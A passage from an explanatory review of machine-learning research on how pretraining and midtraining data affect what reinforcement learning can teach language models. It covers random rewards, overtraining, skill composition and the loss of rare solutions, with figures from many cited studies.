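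The switch to code can explain at most about half of the gain. If the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers instead of 65% would have raised the score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even using code every time would have raised it only to 60.9%, an increase of 11.5 points.

Models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that these models lacked a useful habit for the training to amplify. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why this training amplifies habits.

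Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which holds back large changes in a token's probability, to explain why random rewards can improve a model. With a limit of 20%, clipping can't hold back an increase for a token with a probability of 0.9, because the probability would first have to reach 1.08, but it can hold back a decrease at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.1, it can hold back both increases and decreases. Random updates may therefore drift towards whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises it, the paper argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the improvement, and that a strong model benefits because most of the answers rewarded by chance are right anyway.

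*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models. Memorisation probably explains part of the result, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains on newly generated maths problems.

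Mao and colleagues then separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it writes. They trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after midtraining began, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier version, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. With answers from the later version, it rose by 2.9 and 13.7 points. The gains therefore depended on both the quality of the answers and what the model had learned before training on them.

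The training prompts matter too. Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, a midtrained OLMo 2 model still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction seems to have been enough to make the model produce maths-like text for the random updates to act on, although the best run is weak evidence of what a typical run would do.

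Clay and colleagues compared training with random rewards on narrow and broad sets of prompts. Training on 100 maths prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maths scores, but training on 10,000 varied chatbot requests hardly changed its MATH score and lowered its score on another set of competition problems. Training a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 on a broad set eventually destroyed its performance in maths, general knowledge and instruction following. Training it on 100 maths prompts instead cut its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%, but lowered its general knowledge and instruction-following scores by only two or three points.

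Clay and colleagues attribute this to what the training reinforces. On a narrow set, the model sees the same prompts repeatedly and becomes more confident in its usual answers, which helps if those answers are mostly right. On a broad set, random rewards reinforce any response to any request, and the model's probabilities spread out. But OLMo 3 already solved 86% of GSM8K problems, so its usual answers to school maths were mostly right, and narrow training still ruined them. The narrow sets were also a hundred times smaller, so the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and repetition.

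## How much pretraining is needed, and on what data?

In 2021, only very large models seemed able to learn to follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They sorted 62 datasets into 12 kinds of task, such as translation and sentiment analysis, then fine-tuned Google models of five sizes on some kinds and tested them on others. This instruction tuning substantially improved the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on the new kinds of task, but it made the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse at them.

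Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Later results don't fit this explanation well. *The Flan Collection* (2023) tuned five sizes of T5, another family of Google models, on between 8 and 1,873 tasks. Adding hundreds of tasks improved performance on tasks left out of training, and only the smallest model peaked before reaching the full set. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, hundreds should have been far too many for the smaller T5 models.

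Small models can now follow many precise instructions. The post-trained version of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 70.5% on IFEval in tests by Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Developers now use broader instruction data than FLAN did, often add some of it before fine-tuning, and pretrain small models on far more text, about 3,700 tokens per parameter for SmolLM3. These changes happened at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

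There is probably still a lower limit. *CLASS-IT* (2025) describes instruction tuning for very small models pretrained on roughly as much language as a child hears. The tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task, but the benefit was less clear without that step. But the tests without further training covered grammar and simple facts, so they don't show how well these models could hold a conversation.

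### Fine-tuning a model at different points in its pretraining

Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during pretraining. Researchers can then fine-tune each copy in the same way to see what the extra pretraining adds. Sun and Dredze (2024) did this with OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, in *Amuro & Char*.

They first tested the checkpoints without fine-tuning, using four worked examples in the prompt. On some datasets, such as HellaSwag, scores rose early in pretraining and then levelled off. Fine-tuning didn't improve these scores, even for early checkpoints that still did poorly. On other datasets, such as MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, scores stayed flat throughout pretraining.

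On MNLI, fine-tuning helped every checkpoint, and later checkpoints ended up better than earlier ones, even though their prompted scores had been flat. Pretraining had been preparing the model for the task all along, so a flat prompted score is weak evidence that more pretraining is useless. The improvement slowed after about 424,000 training steps, before the end of pretraining.

Early checkpoints did well only when the test prompt used the same format as the fine-tuning data, while later checkpoints did about as well with an ordinary written instruction. Sun and Dredze infer that the ability to use instructions develops during pretraining. The checkpoints all came from one small model, so the timing may differ in larger ones.

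### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) reports that extra pretraining can eventually make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

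They call this *catastrophic overtraining*, a strong name for a loss of 2% or 3% that took a lot of pretraining to produce. OLMo-1B was trained on around 3,000 tokens per parameter, while a common estimate of the most efficient amount is about 20. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 per parameter.

To look for the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate. Extra pretraining therefore improves the base model but also makes it easier to damage, and past some point the damage outweighs the improvement.

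They also proved that this happens in a simple linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ lowers the error by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to disrupt. If the network has width $d$ and the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, the error after adding noise changes by roughly

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

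If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the final error by 3, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Late in pretraining only weak features are left to learn, so learning each one slightly raises the network's error after the noise.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the sensitivity to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. If we picture the loss as a landscape, a model that takes large steps can't settle in a narrow valley, because it would keep jumping out. When the steps shrink, it can. In a narrow valley, though, even a small change to the weights during fine-tuning can raise the loss a lot. Researchers call this property *sharpness*. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives an approximate rule for the damage:

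$$\text{damage} \propto \text{sharpness} \times (\text{distance moved})^2.$$

By this rule, fine-tuning that moves the weights half as far does a quarter of the damage. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models with different learning rates and found that, at the same fine-tuning loss, models with lower rates kept more of their other abilities. Developers can also limit the damage during pretraining, because a higher peak learning rate or an optimiser that favours wide valleys reduces sharpness.

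The falling learning rate may not be the whole explanation. In the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained, the rate always fell to zero, and longer pretraining still made the models more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so those experiments don't rule out the falling rate as the full explanation. Either way, the problem is how easily fine-tuning disturbs the weights. Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning can prevent the damage, but if the rate is too low, the model may not learn the new task well.

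### Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens

Developers normally use reinforcement learning only after trillions of tokens of pretraining and a round of fine-tuning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early it can work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints, and trained copies of each checkpoint on the same maths problems. Some copies went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers and gave a small reward for correct formatting. Others were trained on one worked solution per problem, and some of those then went through reinforcement learning.

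After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%. The model saw no worked solutions in post-training, so it learned only from its own attempts. From 10 billion tokens on, this method matched the usual fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on pass@1, and beat fine-tuning alone.

A starting success rate of 2% is low but workable, because the team sampled 32 answers per problem. If every problem had that rate, nearly half the groups of 32 would contain at least one correct answer.

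However, the 18% comes from a successful run. For some checkpoints between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, other runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed to improve. In one of them, the reward on held-out problems reached only about 10%, which the model could get from the format alone. Reinforcement learning sometimes worked after 4 billion tokens of pretraining and became reliable at about 10 billion.

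Direct reinforcement learning was less successful on the competition problems in MATH, where it stayed behind the usual sequence throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried using a larger model and adding more maths data. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters and the same 50 billion pretraining tokens, scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion maths-heavy tokens to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger and brought direct reinforcement learning level with fine-tuning.

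Adding the extra data also took less compute than enlarging the model. It increased pretraining compute by about a fifth, while the larger model took about four times as much. But more than a billion of the added tokens were solutions to problems in the style of MATH, so some of the new material closely resembled the test. The team also didn't try adding 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which would have separated the effect of the data's subject from that of its amount.

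The order of training affected pass@32 as well. Reinforcement learning applied directly raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When it followed fine-tuning, it still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so it had less left to learn from them.

Fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 a lot, so direct reinforcement learning started lower and had more room to improve, but it finished at about the same level. When the fine-tuning data included all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@32.

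Direct reinforcement learning hardly changed the model's scores on six tests outside maths, a clear advantage over fine-tuning, which lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. The team also tried averaging one update from each method at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem and preserved the other abilities, but it lowered pass@1.

The 4-billion-token result doesn't show that 4 billion tokens of ordinary web text would be enough. Maths made up 20% of the pretraining data, so the model had probably read around 800 million tokens of maths by that point. The data also included FLAN, so the model had seen tasks written as instructions with answers.

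### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Even if reinforcement learning works early, a developer may do better by pretraining for longer first. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to compare spending compute on pretraining with spending it on reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games from the website Lichess, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

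With a small training budget, it was best to spend almost all of it on pretraining, because reinforcement learning couldn't make up for weak pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model.

Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by a roughly fixed amount, and longer pretraining also made that amount larger. The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of maths text. This is compatible with the results of Bansal and colleagues, since a model can start learning from rewards early and still learn faster from them later.

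In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning well. Chen and colleagues had warned that loss can be misleading, but the chess experiments compared models pretrained on the same kind of text. Loss is probably less useful for comparing models with different pretraining data.

### A small share of the right problems

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated their own pretraining data, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done with biographies. They used a program to write maths word problems with a known number of arithmetic operations, and could put the same calculation in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems, and counted an answer as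 correct only if every step was right.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations in a common setting, but only two-operation problems in a rare one. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of every length, split equally between the two settings. When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models couldn't transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they could, even for problems with 20 operations. The researchers conclude that pretraining has to cover the basics of a subject but doesn't need to include hard examples.

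One per cent here is about 100 million tokens, more than a hundred times the size of the LIMA dataset. We can't tell from the experiment whether the percentage or the number of tokens matters. If it's the number, a much smaller share of a web-sized corpus could be enough.

The difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning also mattered. Zhang and colleagues pretrained another model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which this model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems longer than any in pretraining. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not. They recommend choosing problems that a model fails on one try but solves when given many, and updating the selection as the model improves.

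### Which style of answer wins

Pretraining data also affects how a model answers after reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on maths documents and up to three sets of worked solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, each set in its own recognisable format, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in words. The researchers could therefore tell which set a model's answer resembled.

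During reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, the models quickly settled on one answer format. A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three datasets, began to write almost only TinyGSM-style code during its first pass through the problems. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data, moved towards explanations in words, although at the start such answers were its rarest and were not its most accurate.

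In most but not all runs, reinforcement learning amplified the format that had been most accurate beforehand. One small model had seen OpenMathInstruct1 four times in pretraining and began with 62% of its answers in that style and 28% in TinyGSM's. It switched to TinyGSM's style, and its accuracy rose. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the model began with a similar mix but settled on OpenMathInstruct1's style, and its accuracy fell. Developers therefore can't always predict which style reinforcement learning will amplify from how often the base model uses each one.

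Zhao and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, which is harder than the school problems they practised on.

| Worked solutions in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 (four passes) | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

Reinforcement learning on school problems raised every model's score by 4 to 10 points. But the choice of pretraining data made a difference of almost 30 points before reinforcement learning, and an even larger one afterwards. OpenMathInstruct2 includes many problems based on the MATH training set, so models pretrained on it had already seen problems like those in MATH.

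### Habits of checking and backtracking

A model can also get more out of reinforcement learning if it already has useful ways of working on problems. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$.

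Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check its results, give up on a failing approach, set smaller goals or work backwards from the target.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that used them. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen in reinforcement learning. Solutions with the same habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Replacing the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length did not help, so longer answers alone can't explain the improvement.

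These solutions came from the game itself, so the team also tried ordinary maths text. Checking and backtracking were rare even in maths-focused web pages, so they selected pages that contained such habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers. They made a control set in the same way from pages with almost none of the habits. Llama again matched Qwen after continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, but improved only a little after training on the control set.

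In this case, a model still lacked useful habits after trillions of tokens of pretraining, and it learned them from a few million tokens. The habits helped a lot, but they weren't necessary for all progress, since Llama reached 30% without them. Countdown also suits these habits unusually well, because a player can easily check an attempt and try another. Other tasks may call for different habits.

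### Midtraining as preparation

Developers now often use midtraining to supply such habits and skills before reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker study, in which the same reinforcement learning method worked well on Qwen and failed on Llama. The guide attributes the difference to the reasoning material in Qwen's midtraining. Qwen's developers haven't published that data, so the comparison alone can't prove this. The study provides stronger evidence by midtraining Llama on structured reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that these Llama models performed comparably to stronger Qwen models.

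Midtraining and reinforcement learning also draw on the same limited compute. In experiments with generated word problems, Zhang and colleagues estimated that using one problem in reinforcement learning takes as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of midtraining, because the model writes six long answers and then learns from them. They divided a fixed budget between the two stages, using problems with 11 to 14 operations in both.

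Spending most of the budget on midtraining and about 20% on reinforcement learning worked best for new problems of the same length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was better to spend most of the budget on reinforcement learning. On these longest problems, combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

The evidence from a realistic task is more modest. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares a model with and without 100 billion tokens of midtraining on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. After fine-tuning, the midtrained model solved 63.2% of the problems and the other solved 61.2%. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the scores were 63.0% and 60.4%. Midtraining gave the model a small lead that lasted. But with so few steps and only one run for each model, the test couldn't show whether midtraining also made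 reinforcement learning more effective.

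## Can reinforcement learning build skills the pretrained model lacks?

Good midtraining data can give a model skills before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this by comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions many tries at each problem.

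### More tries for the original model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models and versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH problems. They also tested models trained to write programs and others trained to solve maths problems that include pictures.

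The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 with many tries, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

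Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on competition problems from a dataset called Omni-MATH, and tested it as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
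| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The decline with 256 tries is small and didn't appear in every comparison. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms the team compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model on new problems. On the easier MATH-500, the model in the table led the base model by a point after 150 steps and fell behind only later. The firmer result is that training nearly tripled the one-try score without increasing the number of problems the model could solve at all.

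By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved substantially more problems than the base model, however many tries each had. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger model's solutions can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning methods keep a model within the limits of its base model.

Reinforcement learning in general probably isn't limited to skills a model already has. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned to play Go from scratch and kept improving. But a language model has far more possible outputs to explore than a Go program has moves, and most text unlike its pretraining data is nonsense that earns no reward. The model therefore mostly explores answers that pretraining has already made likely.

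### Lucky guesses

One correct answer in hundreds of tries is an imperfect sign of ability, because a model can guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Guessing may also help the base model more than the trained one, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same answer, which leaves it with fewer different guesses.

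To check whether correct answers to the hardest problems were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in some but fewer than 5% of its attempts, and it wrote at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid solutions for five of the six hard problems they could judge clearly. The results in programming were much like those in maths, and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

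Judging reasoning by hand is difficult, though. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's solutions as an example of correct reasoning, but it contains two arithmetic errors. The problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model uses a sound method but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it still gets the right answer, 73.

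The number of tries is also arbitrary. A model that gives every token some probability would eventually write a correct solution to anything.

### Combining known operations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They used 25 string operations with meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes adjacent repeated letters, which turns "hello" into "helo". Another adds a reversed copy, which turns "helo" into "helooleh". Applying them to "hello" in the opposite order gives "heloleh", so a model has to know both operations and apply them in the right order.

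Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each operation separately. The team had it write solutions with the definitions provided, then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. During reinforcement learning, the model received only the operations' names, and a reward if the final string was right. The team trained it on combinations of some operations and tested it on combinations of others.

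One copy of the model was trained only on single operations. It reached about 90% on those, but stayed below 25% on two-step problems and close to zero on longer ones. Another copy was trained on two-step problems. It solved 64% of new two-step problems, 27% of three-step problems and about 15% of four-step problems, although it had never trained on more than two steps. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. With this method and the same two-step training problems, the model solved only 15% of two-step problems and never more than 2.6% of three-step problems.

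The gap on the longer problems remained with more tries. On five-step problems, a copy trained on both one-step and two-step problems scored 4 points higher than the original with one try and about 25 points higher with 1,024. On one-step and two-step problems, the gap shrank with more tries, as it had for Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used problems the base models could already solve with enough tries, so training provided little incentive to learn anything new.

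Reinforcement learning on combining string operations also improved performance on Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. A model that had learned Countdown's basic arithmetic solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on string combinations, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model trained on the string combinations but not on Countdown's basic arithmetic failed completely. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown directly. Their models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and found solutions with structures absent from training, but remained weak on some lopsided structures.

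Other studies also find that practising skills separately isn't enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought models above 69% on individual maths skills, but in almost all cases they still failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded models for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

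Findings differ on whether a model needs worked examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can help. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five maths problems, with each problem using the previous result. This helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two.

The conflict with Yuan and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because Llama could already solve many of their two-step problems when given enough tries. Their training also skipped any problem on which all 16 sampled answers failed. Llama's pretraining data probably also included a lot of computer code, in which one function often takes another's output. So the rewards strengthened two-step solutions that the model could already sometimes write. More surprisingly, the model could then solve problems with three, four and five steps.

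### Shortcuts that were not in pretraining

When an ordinary language model uses a method that looks new, nobody can be sure the method was absent from its pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model on invented rules for rewriting strings. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" in one step and "bc" to "a" in another. The pretraining data contained only single steps like these.

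In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. It earned a reward for the right final symbol in the right format, whatever steps it used. On harder problems, even the best solution made of single steps exceeded the token limit. The model first got better at single steps. Later it began replacing "bae" with "a" directly and making two separate replacements at once. It reused many of these shortcuts on later problems.

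On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 tries each, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve such problems within 16 tries. Because the researchers could check every step against the rules, they know that the shortcuts were valid and that the pretraining data contained no examples of them. This is stronger evidence of a new method than a higher score would be. But the model could start earning rewards because 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve with single steps.

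Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts too, but most were invalid. It trains the model to imitate every successful answer in full, including any bad steps that didn't spoil the result. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes a bad step less likely if that step appears more often in the failures.

### Two measurements before training

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these studies reach different conclusions because their models started in different states. Qu proposes taking two measurements before reinforcement learning. *Full-solution support* is how often a model can produce a complete correct solution within a practical number of tries, measured by pass@k. *Primitive coverage* is how well it can carry out each primitive skill, a single operation that the solution needs, when told which one to use. If $q_j$ is its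 success rate on operation $j$, the coverage of a problem $x$ is

$$c(x) = \min_j q_j.$$

Qu defines coverage as the lowest success rate across the operations because one unreliable operation can make the whole solution wrong. A model with success rates of 99%, 95% and 20% on three operations has a coverage of 20%.

The two measurements give three main situations:

- If both are high, reinforcement learning can make existing solutions more likely. Qu places the results of Yue and colleagues here.
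- If the model can do the operations but rarely completes a solution, it has to learn to combine them. Rewards can teach this only if some attempts succeed. The string experiments of Yuan and colleagues belong here.
- If the model lacks some of the operations as well, it probably needs more midtraining or fine-tuning first.

In a fourth result, a model solves whole problems but fails the separate operations. This suggests a problem with the measurements. The model may be using a different method from the one the researcher assumed.

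To test the idea, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. For example, F turns 52817 into 28175, and G then turns 28175 into 58175. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right. All three models went through the same reinforcement learning, but they had learned different things in fine-tuning beforehand. The table shows their success rates on 150 new problems, with one try at each, before and after reinforcement learning.

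| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 worked combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 worked combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 worked combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
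| F and G, then 300 worked combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models could do F and G perfectly after learning them separately, but this wasn't enough for either Qwen model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Training on a hundred worked examples of combining them first led to a few successes that could then be rewarded. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 6.4% to 45.2% with one try per problem, and from 18.0% to 48.2% with 64. The gain with 64 tries shows that training did more than make its earlier successes reliable.

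The same pattern appears with longer chains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models that went straight to reinforcement learning on four-step string problems stayed below 3%. Models that were first fine-tuned on combinations scored 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised their scores to 50–61%.

Gemma seems to be an exception because it improved without any worked combinations, but it could already solve a few problems on rare attempts. It had failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems, 64 for each of the 150. But when Qu checked the 2,000 training problems, Gemma had solved six at least once in 64 tries. If that means about six successes in 128,000 attempts, we would expect less than one success in 9,600 attempts. So a model can fail every test attempt and still have a success rate of about 0.005%, which in this case was enough for reinforcement learning to start from.

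The models that learned F and then trained on 300 worked combinations had seen G only inside longer problems. They almost always failed when asked to do G alone, but they sometimes used it correctly in a full solution, and reinforcement learning raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. A model that fails a test of one operation may therefore still be able to use it in a longer solution.

This is a problem for the second measurement, and Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show it predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't. After the same 100 worked combinations, though, the models that knew both operations solved some problems, while those that knew only F solved none. Knowing the separate operations seems to reduce the number of worked combinations a model needs, even when that knowledge isn't enough for it to learn from rewards alone.

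### Losing rare solutions

Reinforcement learning can also remove abilities. The fall from 69.1% to 63.9% in Yue and colleagues' experiment means the model stopped solving some problems it had previously solved in a few of its 256 tries. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why this can happen even though training never rewards a wrong answer.

With unlimited samples, it shouldn't happen. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability $w$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows the reward. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, the new probability is

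$$\frac{w e^{\beta}}{w e^{\beta} + 1 - w},$$

which is higher than $w$ whenever $w$ is above zero. With $w = 0.01$ and $\beta = 5$, it is about 0.6.

In practice, training samples only a few answers to a problem at a time. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and those groups provide no signal to learn from. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters, generally making the model more likely to use its usual approach. The rare solution may become even less likely before the model produces it and earns a reward.

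If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, its score with one try barely changes, but its chance of solving the problem within 256 tries falls from 92% to 23%.

Zhou predicted that most of the losses would be on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. On easier problems, training gets enough correct answers to reinforce, and on harder ones there is little to lose. A study of 3,000 problems with Qwen2.5-7B fitted this prediction. Zhou then changed the training so that problems the base model failed in all eight tries were used only to keep the model close to its original probabilities. This improved results with both one try and many. But the model no longer learns from rewards on those problems, so this method protects rare solutions without helping the model find new ones.

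Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. When Bansal and colleagues applied it directly to early checkpoints, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

### Evidence from larger models

Small synthetic tasks let researchers control what a model has learned and check every step it takes. Experiments on these tasks can show that rewards can produce a new combination or shortcut, but not how often this happens in a frontier model, whose pretraining data includes a great many worked combinations. Real problems also rarely divide into two known operations. A proof or a large program can usually be broken down in several ways, so it's harder to measure which parts a model can already do.

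Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a more realistic model, the ordinary pretrained language model Qwen3-4B, to simplify logic circuits. It again learned valid shortcuts, and in 16 tries it found short solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on a type of circuit for which training had never required them.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, provide evidence from a larger model and a practical task. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal statements of what a correct program must do. The statements were written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They fine-tuned the model on 19,492 examples, then used reinforcement learning. An answer had to compile, pass test cases and satisfy language-model judges, but the reward gave partial credit.

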